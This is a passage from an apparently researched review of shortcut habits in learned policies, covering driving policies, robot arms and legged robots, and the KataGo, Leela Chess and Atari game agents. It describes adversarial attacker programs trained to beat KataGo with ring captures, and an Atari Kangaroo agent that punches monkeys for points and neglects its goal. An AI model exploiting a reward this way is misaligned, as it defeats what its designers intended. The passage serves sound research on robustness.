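*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) is the most thorough recent search for such habits. It studies a policy, also called PlanT 2.0, whose input is a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. Each object has a type, a speed and a box that gives its position, size and orientation. The policy also receives a coarse road map, the route and the speed limit. A researcher can move a parked car two metres by changing a number, without altering an image background that might also affect the result. If the policy then plans badly, the cause can't be a failure to recognise objects in an image.

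PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert. The table compares their driving scores. A driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Scores on the validation routes use a version of this formula adjusted for long distances.

| Benchmark | Routes | PlanT 2.0 | Expert |
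|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA validation routes | 20, averaging 12.4 km | 28.6 | 61.55 |
| Bench2Drive | 220, about 150 m each | 92.4 | 97.02 |
| Longest6 v2 | 36, about 1.5 km each | 74.7 | 73 |

The policy scored close to its expert on short routes and slightly higher on Longest6 v2, which leaves out the newer, harder traffic situations. On the long validation routes, it scored less than half as much as the expert, and a version trained without recordings from the routes' town scored only 13.4.

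Gerstenecker and colleagues edited a scene in which roadworks block the car's lane. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the policy still planned to swerve. When they moved them to the right of the car's lane, it again adjusted its path. Finally, they returned the roadworks to their original position and removed the traffic cones but kept the large warning sign in front of them. The policy then planned to drive straight into the obstruction. The cones triggered the change of path more or less wherever they stood, and the sign had no visible effect.

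These were individual examples, and the policy was only planning. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) later tested it while it drove, using pairs of routes that were identical except for one change. With the cones removed and the sign left standing, its score fell from 100 to 0. The score combines the driving score with the share of routes completed without an infraction, so zero means that it never completed a route without one. It also swerved fully for roadworks in a neighbouring lane and for a mailbox on the centre line.

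In the 2025 study, the researchers also varied the distance between the car and the roadworks. At moderate distances, the planned lane change worked. When they moved the car closer, the policy planned roughly the same curve instead of a sharper one, and the path ran into the obstacle. They concluded that the policy had memorised the expert's lane changes, which vary very little in the training data.

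The policy also used the angle of its own car as a cue for when to go. In four scenes where oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass an obstacle, the researchers turned the car a little at a time. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, despite the oncoming traffic. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, so in the recordings it is safe for a car at that angle to go.

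Another habit involved a scripted event in which a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car. The policy recognises the distinctive arrangement of parked cars and brakes before any of them has moved. But the simulator times the manoeuvre by the speed of the approaching car, so braking early delays it. The policy's car then gets closer to the stationary car than it ever did in training. At less than six metres, the policy planned to drive on at 36 km/h, as if the danger had passed.

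Some problems came partly from information missing from the policy's input. Gerstenecker and colleagues left out the car's current speed because including it made the policy worse, which they attributed to causal confusion. Without it, the policy appeared to use the speed limit as a substitute. When they raised the limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian, as though the car were going faster and needed more room to brake. On some rural roads, the policy repeatedly hit fences, which the expert takes into account but the policy's input omits.

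The policy also scraped past obstacles, often because it returned to its lane too soon. The expert uses the same steering controller and does not have this problem, so the fault had to lie in the planned path. The expert leaves so little clearance that a small copying error is enough to cause contact. After a collision, the policy often tried to keep driving. Its training data contained only successful runs, so it had no examples of what to do after a crash.

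### Are the expert and the dataset to blame?

Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute most of these habits to a rigid expert and a narrow range of training scenes. The perturbations establish several of the triggers. The researchers also report that the expert's lane changes hardly vary and that the dataset contains no crashes. They did not test whether these gaps caused the habits, though the explanation is plausible. They recommend more varied obstacles and expert behaviour, but leave it to others to check whether retraining the policy on such data removes the habits.

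One of their experiments gives the idea some indirect support. They retrained PlanT 2.0 without the road map, and its Bench2Drive score was no worse (93.3 against 92.4, well within the variation between seeds). If a policy can pass these tests without a map of the lanes, training may do little to teach it which lane an obstacle is in.

Studies that changed the expert provide better evidence that its style shapes a policy. PDM-Lite normally slows down for pedestrians even when a parked vehicle still hides them. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, 2024) adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, when the pedestrian was in plain view. Policies trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's own collision rate stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues stopped the expert from reacting to things that the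 policy's sensors could not detect, and made it more cautious. With the same network and amount of data, the policy's score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.51 to 34.05.

Neither study tested the habits found in PlanT 2.0. Nguyen and colleagues also changed several things about the expert at once, so their result does not show which change mattered.

The Fail2Drive results suggest that the expert only partly explains which cues a policy learns. TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser that uses a camera and lidar (a laser scanner), also learned from PDM-Lite. Its score in the roadworks scenes fell from 33.15 to zero when the researchers removed the warning sign, which PlanT 2.0 had ignored. The score of SimLingo, a camera-based policy that learned from the same expert, fell only from 75.74 to 56.12. TransFuser++ was already doing badly in these scenes, so its result is weaker evidence than PlanT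 2.0's fall from 100. Still, if policies with the same expert learn different cues, something else, such as the input, the architecture or the seed, must also affect which cues they learn.

The researchers' choice of input may have contributed to PlanT 2.0's swerving. They included static objects only when the objects came from roadworks scenes, since no other static obstacles mattered in CARLA. The policy may therefore never have seen a cone or other fixed object that it could safely ignore. Retraining it with harmless objects at the roadside, while leaving the expert unchanged, would help show how much of the swerving comes from that choice.

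## What odd habits do robot policies show, and which have been traced?

Researchers have traced some habits of robot policies further than PlanT 2.0's swerving has been traced, by changing the training and then testing the new policy. The two best understood are lopsided movement in legged robots and the tendency of robot arms to carry out a familiar task regardless of the instruction.

### Lopsided gaits

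Simulated walkers often learn to move their left and right legs differently, even when the body and the reward are both symmetric, so the cause of the habit is not obvious. *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues, 2019) describes such asymmetries as common in standard reinforcement learning tasks.

A likely answer is that training amplifies an accident, as it would for a warehouse robot that happened to lean left early on. Suppose a policy leads with its left leg with probability p and with its right leg otherwise, earning average rewards R_L and R_R. If one adjustable number sets p through a logistic (S-shaped) function, the expected reward changes with that number at a rate of p(1 − p)(R_L − R_R). At first both legs are equally clumsy, so the rate is zero and training favours neither. Then a few left-led steps happen to go well, p rises, and practice raises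 R_L above R_R. As p approaches 1, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero, so the policy would be slow to switch even if leading with the right had become the better choice.

Abdolhosseini and colleagues point to earlier work on this winner-take-all effect but did not test whether it caused the lopsided gaits. They tested remedies. A policy π is symmetric if π(M(s)) = M(π(s)), where M swaps left and right, so that a mirrored situation produces the mirrored action. They tried four ways of getting there:

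- adding a mirrored copy of every experience to the training data
- penalising the policy for any difference between its mirrored and unmirrored behaviour
- learning half of each stride and mirroring it for the other half
- building the network so that it can only be symmetric

In a simulated 3D walker, a measure of the mismatch between left and right joint movements was 2.16 for the policy trained without a symmetry constraint and between 0.19 and 1.61 for those trained with one. The unconstrained policy still earned the most reward. Its uneven gait had not lowered its reward, which helps explain why training did not correct it. But on a harder course of stepping blocks, the unconstrained policy made no progress in any of its five runs.

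A symmetric policy can still produce a lopsided gait. If the robot starts with its left foot in front, the policy may keep that foot in front, and it would do the same with the right foot if the robot had started with that one forward. Perfect symmetry also makes it hard to set off from a symmetric pose, because both legs receive the same command. Some simulated characters ended up hopping.

*Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (Mittal, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate habit in ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In simulation, the policy usually learned to climb a box in only one direction, always starting with the same leg. If the robot started the other way round, it turned on the spot, climbed up and turned back on top of the box. The researchers write that an asymmetry tends to grow with further training once it arises.

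The training schedule, rather than random early success, may explain the preference for climbing forwards. The robot always faced the box early in training, and the researchers only later started it at random angles. But the schedule can't explain the preference for one leg, or the results of another task, in which the robot had to push a cube. The cube and its target appeared in all directions, but the policy typically pushed with only two of the robot's legs and turned around to bring them into position.

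Training on mirrored experience made both habits much weaker. For climbing, the largest difference in reward between equivalent goals fell from 1.02 to 0.12, and the average reward rose from 15.5 to 17.5. For pushing, the difference fell from 2.26 to 0.42. Mittal and colleagues also tested the climbing policies on a real ANYmal in their laboratory. The unconstrained policy's rapid turns often led to missteps and perception failures, which the policy trained on mirrored experience avoided.

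These results don't establish that early luck caused the asymmetry. Mirrored experience would reduce an asymmetry whether it came from luck, the training schedule or a bias in the simulator, so it can lessen the problem without identifying the cause. A simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, provides better evidence that an initial asymmetry can persist. Mittal and colleagues varied the size of the random starting weights and found that larger weights made the policy less symmetric both at the start and after training, even with mirrored experience. To test the role of luck directly, researchers could train many walkers that differ only in their random seed and count how many favour each leg. A roughly even split would make a hidden bias in the simulator unlikely.

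More recent work, such as *Beyond Topology* (2025), builds the robot's symmetry and the layout of its joints into the network. It covers the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid G1, and includes tests in which a joint fails on one side of the Go2. Mittal and colleagues are wary of enforcing exact symmetry because real robots are not quite symmetric, with uneven loads and motors that wear at different rates.

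### Robots in commercial use

All the robot cases described here come from simulators or laboratories, so it is unclear how common such habits are in commercial robots. Tesla's phantom braking became public because drivers could complain to a regulator with the power to question the company. If a warehouse arm keeps reaching for the wrong shelf, mostly the customer's staff and the supplier will notice, and neither has much reason to publish it. Habits that don't stop a robot from doing its job, such as a lopsided walk, may not seem worth reporting.

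Developers describe some problems in general terms. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, writes in *π0.7* (2026) that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the recordings will often ignore language instructions there. This describes how such models learn, not an incident at a customer's site. The company reports that its newer model can follow instructions that go against such a pattern, in tasks designed to test this.

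### Doing the familiar task

Much of the evidence about ignored instructions comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran published LIBERO-trained models without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of runs and π0.5 in 51.7%, compared with about 97% for both with instructions. Both fell to about 10% in the one group of tasks that all share a scene, because they had been inferring the task from the scene.

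The researchers then gave the models new instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of runs and the scene's old task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 0.4% and 78.6%. The models came with this habit, and nobody had planted it. In one group of tasks, removing the object that the old task involved raised the average success rate of three models from 20% to 40%, so that object is part of the trigger.

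Ordinary tests can easily miss that a robot policy makes little use of its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. A developer who saw only the 47.8% would have little reason to suspect that the instructions hardly mattered.

Some models respond to the instruction but go to the wrong place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in simulation and recorded where the gripper first closed. When asked for a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the location of the old task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the newly named object had stood during training, even though it was now somewhere else.

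This makes Fang and colleagues' figures harder to interpret. If the old task's object now stands where the new task's object used to be, a model that has memorised the new object's position will pick up the old object, and the run will look as though the model ignored the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism in π0.5. The instruction can affect the arm's movements directly or through the image, where it helps locate the object. In 200 runs with a moved object, the unaltered model reached it 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In familiar scenes, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 runs even with the direct route blocked. The model can therefore find the moved object to some extent, but the direct route biases the arm towards the memorised position.

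A single word can trigger a movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that GR00T-N1.6, a robot model, followed instructions about position in 100% of tests but instructions about colour in only 5%. In training, the word "red" had appeared with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object at the top, the model still moved down.

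A policy can also take its cue from the robot's own joint positions. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes a robot that mostly jittered in place. The post is a student's account of an entry in the BEHAVIOR-1K challenge, which uses simulated household tasks. The team concluded that the policy was continuing whatever movement the joint positions implied and had never learned to start one. This resembles the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues found in simulated cars. To fix the problem, the team hid the joint positions during part of training, but the post gives no figures for how much this helped.

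### Why the camera can stand in for the task

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of where these habits come from. It examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot runs that many laboratories recorded separately. Each laboratory tended to film a few tasks in a few settings, and the settings rarely overlapped. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one dataset.

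For example, the researchers told three models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, a task from one dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another dataset.

The formal argument treats the task as a variable u and an irrelevant feature, such as the camera's viewpoint, as v. Suppose there are two datasets of equal size with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and that within each dataset every viewpoint is equally likely for every task. The viewpoint then reveals which dataset a recording came from, and so which half of the tasks it could belong to. That is exactly one bit of information. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy of u and v, a measure of how varied they are, and get

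4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints in each, C is 12 bits and the result is 0.25.

Overlap between the datasets also helps by lowering the limit on the result. If K measures this overlap, from 0 for none to 4 for complete, the result is at most (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K). With C still at 12 and K at 2, the limit is about 0.14.

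If the datasets' viewpoints don't overlap, the viewpoint always identifies the dataset, however varied each dataset is. More variety only increases how much about the task can't be predicted from the viewpoint. The formula describes only the data, so it doesn't show whether a network will learn to use the cue.

Xing and colleagues therefore built the cue into the training data themselves. In LIBERO, they trained three models on two groups of tasks, each filmed from a different range of viewpoints, then tested them with the viewpoints swapped. Widening each range or moving the ranges closer together reduced all three models' reliance on this cue. But increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own made one model's success rate on the swapped tests fall to zero.

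The researchers repeated the test on a real robot arm, using π0. Each of two objects appeared in the recordings from only one of two cameras. With the cameras swapped, the model succeeded in 20% of tests and often went for the wrong object. Success rose to 75% when the researchers added recordings of a third object, filmed by both cameras. The larger amount of data could partly explain this, but using software to generate the missing camera views of the existing recordings also raised success, to 55%.

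So a gap in the data can produce the habit, and filling the gap can remove it. This explanation is plausible for the models that reached for the Coke can, but it is unproven because Xing and colleagues did not identify which cue those models were using.

The training data can't fully explain these habits either. *When Listening Becomes Easier* trained several models on the same recordings, which contained the same kind of planted viewpoint cue. π0 did the wrong task in 99% of swapped tests, while SmolVLA never did. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's pretrained vision and language network with an older version, the rate rose to 45%. SmolVLA can still pick up such habits, since it was one of the models that Zhang and colleagues saw return to the old task's location.

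### Did the habit shrink?

Several groups have tried to remove the habit without collecting more varied recordings. *When Listening Becomes Easier* uses a method called task scrubbing. During training, a small extra network learns to predict the task from the image features, while the visual part of the policy learns to make that prediction harder. The image features then no longer reliably indicate the task, so the policy learns to rely on the instruction.

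In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) train the policy to predict, for the next few camera frames, features that stay the same when the viewpoint, lighting or background changes. Predicting ordinary features of those frames left the habit almost as strong as before. On a real robot, using the stable features of the current frame worked about as well as predicting those of future frames, which suggests that the stability matters more than the prediction.

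Fang and colleagues leave the original policy unchanged and train a second one that never sees instructions. They then exaggerate the difference between the two policies' actions. If a₁ is the original policy's action and a₀ is the second policy's, the robot carries out a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀), with ω set to 1.5 for π0.5.

The table shows how often, or how strongly, each model did the wrong task before and after the change. The decimals are scores and the percentages are rates, so you can't compare figures between studies.

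| Source | Model and setting | Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, third object | π0, laboratory arm | Planted | 0.6 | 0 |
| *When Listening Becomes Easier* | π0, simulation | Planted | 99% | 0% |
| *When Listening Becomes Easier* | π0.5, simulation | Planted | 100% | 28% |
| *When Listening Becomes Easier* | SmolVLA with older network, laboratory robot | Planted | 100% | 0% |
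| Kim and colleagues | Their own model, simulation | Planted | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Kim and colleagues | Their own model, laboratory robot | Planted | 47.2% | 0% |
| Fang and colleagues | π0.5, simulation | Found | 60.9% | 36.2% |

The 28% for π0.5 is an average over policies trained with three seeds. Task scrubbing worked for two of the policies, but the third still did the wrong task in about 90% of tests. π0.5's success rate on the original, unswapped tests also fell from 66% to 45%. In simulation, π0 stopped doing the wrong task altogether, but it completed the right one in only 48% of swapped tests.

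Most of the planted habits disappeared almost completely, while the habit that Fang and colleagues found in published models only shrank. Zhang and colleagues also had only partial success with π0.5. They strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one, which raised the share of runs in which the model reached a moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%. The difference between planted and published habits may be due to the method, because the researchers who planted a cue also retrained the policy, whereas Fang's and Zhang's groups adjusted the output of a finished one. Habits found in published models could also be harder to remove, perhaps because they depend on several cues at once.

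Testing task scrubbing on a habit that nobody planted would help settle this. The method requires a label for each task but no knowledge of which cue the policy uses, so it could in principle be applied to models like those that reached for the Coke can. So far, its developers have tested it only on pairs of tasks.

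## Which odd habits persist in game-playing programs, and why?

KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than human professionals in ordinary games, but amateurs can beat it by surrounding a ring of its stones, which it treats as safe until it is too late. This habit has survived repeated attempts to remove it. Robot researchers have mostly succeeded in removing habits that they planted themselves, but nobody planted this one.

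Games suit this kind of investigation because the rules determine who won and test games take few resources to run. David Wu, KataGo's creator, has also published networks from throughout its training, so other researchers can test each one.

### How a ring of stones beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first is captured.

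Occasionally a group of stones connects to itself in a ring, with enemy stones inside. In the attack on KataGo, the opponent plays a small group for KataGo to encircle, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere while the ring loses its liberties. By the time KataGo responds, the opponent can capture the whole ring, which is often large enough to decide the game.

The mistake is surprising because KataGo looks ahead. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each player is to win. A tree search then plays out the promising moves and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. But if the network also misjudges the ring in those later positions, more searching can repeat the error instead of correcting it.

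In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found the weakness by training a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. They added a hand-written rule that prevented this and trained again, and the new attacker learned to capture rings. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that was searching deeply enough to be superhuman.

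The attacker loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by exploitability. A policy's exploitability is w − v, where w is the share of games the best possible opponent would win against it and v is the share an opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often and there are no draws, v is 0.5. The attacker's 97% win rate then means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

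Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several other strong Go programs, so the cause is probably something these programs share. In an interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu suggests that the networks have learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for ring-shaped ones. For example, an eye usually offers no lasting protection if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a ring can survive with two such eyes, because the stones beside each eye are also connected round the other side of the loop.

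People can be fooled by this shape too, but they usually understand it once somebody explains it. Wu says nobody is entirely sure why networks make the mistake. Testing the mechanism he suggests would mean examining the network's internal activity. The repairs described below tested possible origins of the mistake instead.

The table shows how often ring attacks beat KataGo before and after attempts to repair it, and how often they beat a program with a different kind of network. "Retrained" means that researchers trained an earlier attacker further against the version in that row.

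| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions added to training | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more ring positions added | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
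| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

### Adding rings to the training data

KataGo learns by playing against itself, and rings are rare in those games. In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of them from positions based on the attack. He later added ring positions found by online players, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original attacker no longer won any games against the resulting network.

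But when the researchers trained the attacker further, it learned to win with slightly different rings and beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games. Wu added positions from that attack in February 2024. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May network, even though KataGo used sixteen times as much search. The new rings were larger and more oblong, but a human player would find them no harder to handle.

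Adding examples stopped the attack they were based on, so a shortage of examples contributed to the weakness. But the network learned much less from the added examples than a person would. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the same experiments, KataGo's developer explains that fights involving rings vary in many ways. The ring may be large or small and have a big eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside may be alive or dead. Ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of fight. Self-play covers ordinary fights fairly well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings.

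This makes it hard to refute the idea that KataGo only needs more data. Whenever a new attack succeeds, somebody can argue that the training data lacked that particular kind of ring. A better test would leave one kind of ring out of training, vary the number of examples of the other kinds, and measure how accurately the network evaluates the missing kind. If accuracy improved steadily with more examples, a much larger collection might be enough.

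While searching for new attacks, Tseng and colleagues found a separate quirk in KataGo. They trained an attacker that won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using rings. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back. Go's "superko" rule forbade the recapture because it would have recreated an earlier position, and the attacker used the delay to bring a dead group back to life.

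The developer tested the network directly by changing which version of the superko rule it was given, and its predictions for these positions stayed the same. The network also receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids, so the mistake isn't due to missing information. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from similar shapes in ordinary games, which are usually harmless. More search fixes this mistake more easily than the ring weakness, because the trouble is only two or three moves ahead.

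### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Another suspected cause is the narrow range of opponents in self-play. If both copies of KataGo rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the ring survives and the game provides no evidence that the rating was wrong.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo against attackers. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defending network until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker to beat the new defender. About 18% of the defender's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play. At 256 visits, the defenders quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker they were training with. They rarely reached 100%, even though the attacker otherwise played weakly.

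The last attacker still won 42% of games against the last defender at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate attacker from an early version of the original one that had not yet learned to capture rings. It still learned to capture them, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A developer who tested the defence only against this attacker at 4,096 visits might conclude that the weakness was almost gone.

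Nine rounds were not enough, but a wider range of opponents might still help. Each attacker was trained further from the previous one, and all of them attacked rings. The defender also started from an existing KataGo network, so some of that network's evaluations may have survived the new training. Producing more varied attackers with the current method would take a lot of computation, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

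### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's network was mainly convolutional when Wang and colleagues attacked it. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information may need many layers to cross the board. Wu proposed that such a network might learn a local method of deciding whether a group is alive, which could fail for large groups. But the network was never entirely local, because Wu had added components that gather information from the whole board at once.

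Tseng and colleagues tested the proposal by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which each part of the board can directly affect every other part within a single layer. They started from random weights and trained it entirely on its own games, using the equivalent of 563 days on one graphics processor. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it uses 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

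The transformer also misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. That share is small, but this attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs.

Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the weakness, but it may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues cite other work in which a network combining convolutional and transformer layers was more resistant to ring attacks, though still vulnerable. Their own transformer was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, so we can't tell from its 78% loss rate whether transformers are more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks of equal strength. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

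### Self-play or deep learning?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably the training method or deep learning more generally, and they consider self-play a likely candidate. The training method comes from AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that combined self-play with tree search. KataGo and other leading open-source Go programs use the same basic design.

This argument by elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete. The programs also share the rules they train on, a reward for winning and a search guided by the network. Nobody in these experiments trained an equally strong program without self-play and tested it with rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that approximates a strategy no opponent can exploit. They did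 not try either on Go. Testing whether deep learning is the cause would be even harder, because no Go program without a deep network is comparably strong.

Self-play and deep learning may also be jointly responsible for the weakness. According to Wu, self-play produces too few rings, and neural networks need far more examples than people do. Either a training method that produced many kinds of ring or a network that could learn the idea of a ring from a few examples might remove the weakness. Similarly, either cutting the pause from the recordings or choosing a different network could prevent Cowling's robot arm from freezing.

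In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considered the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings would still cause mistakes.

KataGo has since begun moving to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models. They released the first official version to support transformers on 29 July 2026. According to KataGo's training site, they uploaded the first ones to the main training run on 25 August and began switching self-play to them. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer. The developers don't mention ring-shaped groups in their announcements, so it is unclear how the new networks handle them. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that the new architecture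 alone has solved the problem.

### Slow wins in chess

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, learned by the same general method as KataGo. It became known for making apparently pointless moves in endgames it had already won, which delayed checkmate without giving up the win. Chess players call this "trolling".

The reward is the most likely reason a program passes up a faster win. AlphaZero-style training scores a finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, regardless of its length. The value of a position is the expected score. If one move leads to certain checkmate in three moves and another leads to certain checkmate in thirty, both have a value of 1, so nothing in the objective favours the faster win.

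Discounting later rewards would make faster wins worth more. If each extra move multiplied the reward by 0.99, a win in three moves would be worth about 0.97 and a win in thirty about 0.74. Leela's training has no such discount. Its network also makes small errors, and when several moves win, a tiny overestimate can make a slower one look best.

The search does little to correct this. Haque, Wei and Müller explain in *On the Road to Perfection?* that the search repeatedly explores the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimated value of the positions that follow the move, and U is a bonus for moves that the network favours but the search has not explored much. If several winning moves have nearly the same Q, the choice between them depends largely on U, and neither term directly rewards a shorter game.

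Some chess players put more of the blame on the search. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020), one user recalled that a version of another program, Komodo, also dawdled when it used tree search. The user said Komodo's developers blamed the combination of tree search and endgame tables, which list the correct result for positions with few pieces. Another user thought that tables giving the exact number of moves to checkmate would make Leela's dawdling less noticeable.

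The Komodo example is only one user's recollection, but it is plausible because a program whose only objective is to win can take longer than necessary, however it acquired that objective. The two explanations are also compatible, since neither Leela's reward nor its search favours faster wins. To separate them, researchers could run the same network with a different search, then keep the original search and train a network with a reward that favours faster wins.

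Leela's developers later added a "moves left" output, which predicts how much longer the game will last. This can make the program win faster only if the search uses the prediction, for example by choosing the shorter of two equally good wins. Comparing games with this preference on and off would be a good test of the explanation, but Haque and colleagues mention the output without reporting whether it shortened Leela's wins.

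Their own experiments measured whether Leela made mistakes that changed the result. They tested a version with this output on endgames with three or four pieces, where the tables give the right answer, and counted any winning move as correct. In endgames with a king and queen against a king and rook, a strong Leela network using 400 simulations per move made 46 mistakes in 1,579,833 positions, or about one in 34,000. Leela can therefore take longer than necessary to win and still be almost perfect by the standard it trained on.

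Delaying checkmate carries some risk, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Haque and colleagues left it to future work to measure how often Leela delays checkmate and how often this rule might turn a win into a draw.

Better evidence about a reward's effect comes from Kangaroo, an Atari game in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey. Policies often learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points than rescuing the joey. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and a policy trained with it completed the level. They also removed inputs they considered unimportant, so the reward was not the only change. Still, the original scoring explains the punching well, and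 the new policy's behaviour fits that explanation.

### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

The same researchers found a less obvious habit in Pong, a simple Atari game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%. A policy can therefore play well by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

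Delfosse and colleagues built a policy that people can read. It takes a list of the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree, which is a series of simple comparisons, then chooses the action. In Pong, the tree chose actions based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

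The researchers then tested the policy in a version of Pong where the opponent was invisible but still playing. Its score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary neural networks that learned from the screen images, whose reasoning nobody could read in the same way. Those networks had looked sensible on importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball but did not show what the networks used each one for.

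A policy's failure against an invisible opponent is weak evidence that it relied on the opponent's paddle, because the unfamiliar screen could also cause the failure. The researchers therefore also tested a version of the game in which the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after it returned the ball. The screen looked normal, but the paddle no longer showed where the ball was going. The policies did badly there too, which makes it more likely that they were relying on the paddle's movement.

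When the researchers removed the opponent from the readable policy's inputs and retrained it, the policy learned to play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. This explanation is strong by the standards set out earlier because the trigger is the opponent's paddle position, the readable tree shows how the policy uses it, and removing the cue before training prevents the habit. The evidence for the ordinary networks is less direct and consists mainly of the same failures in the altered games.

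Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this approach to other Atari games. They created more than 200 variations by changing values in the games' memory. Most were meant to make the games easier or keep them equally difficult. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields by as little as one pixel.

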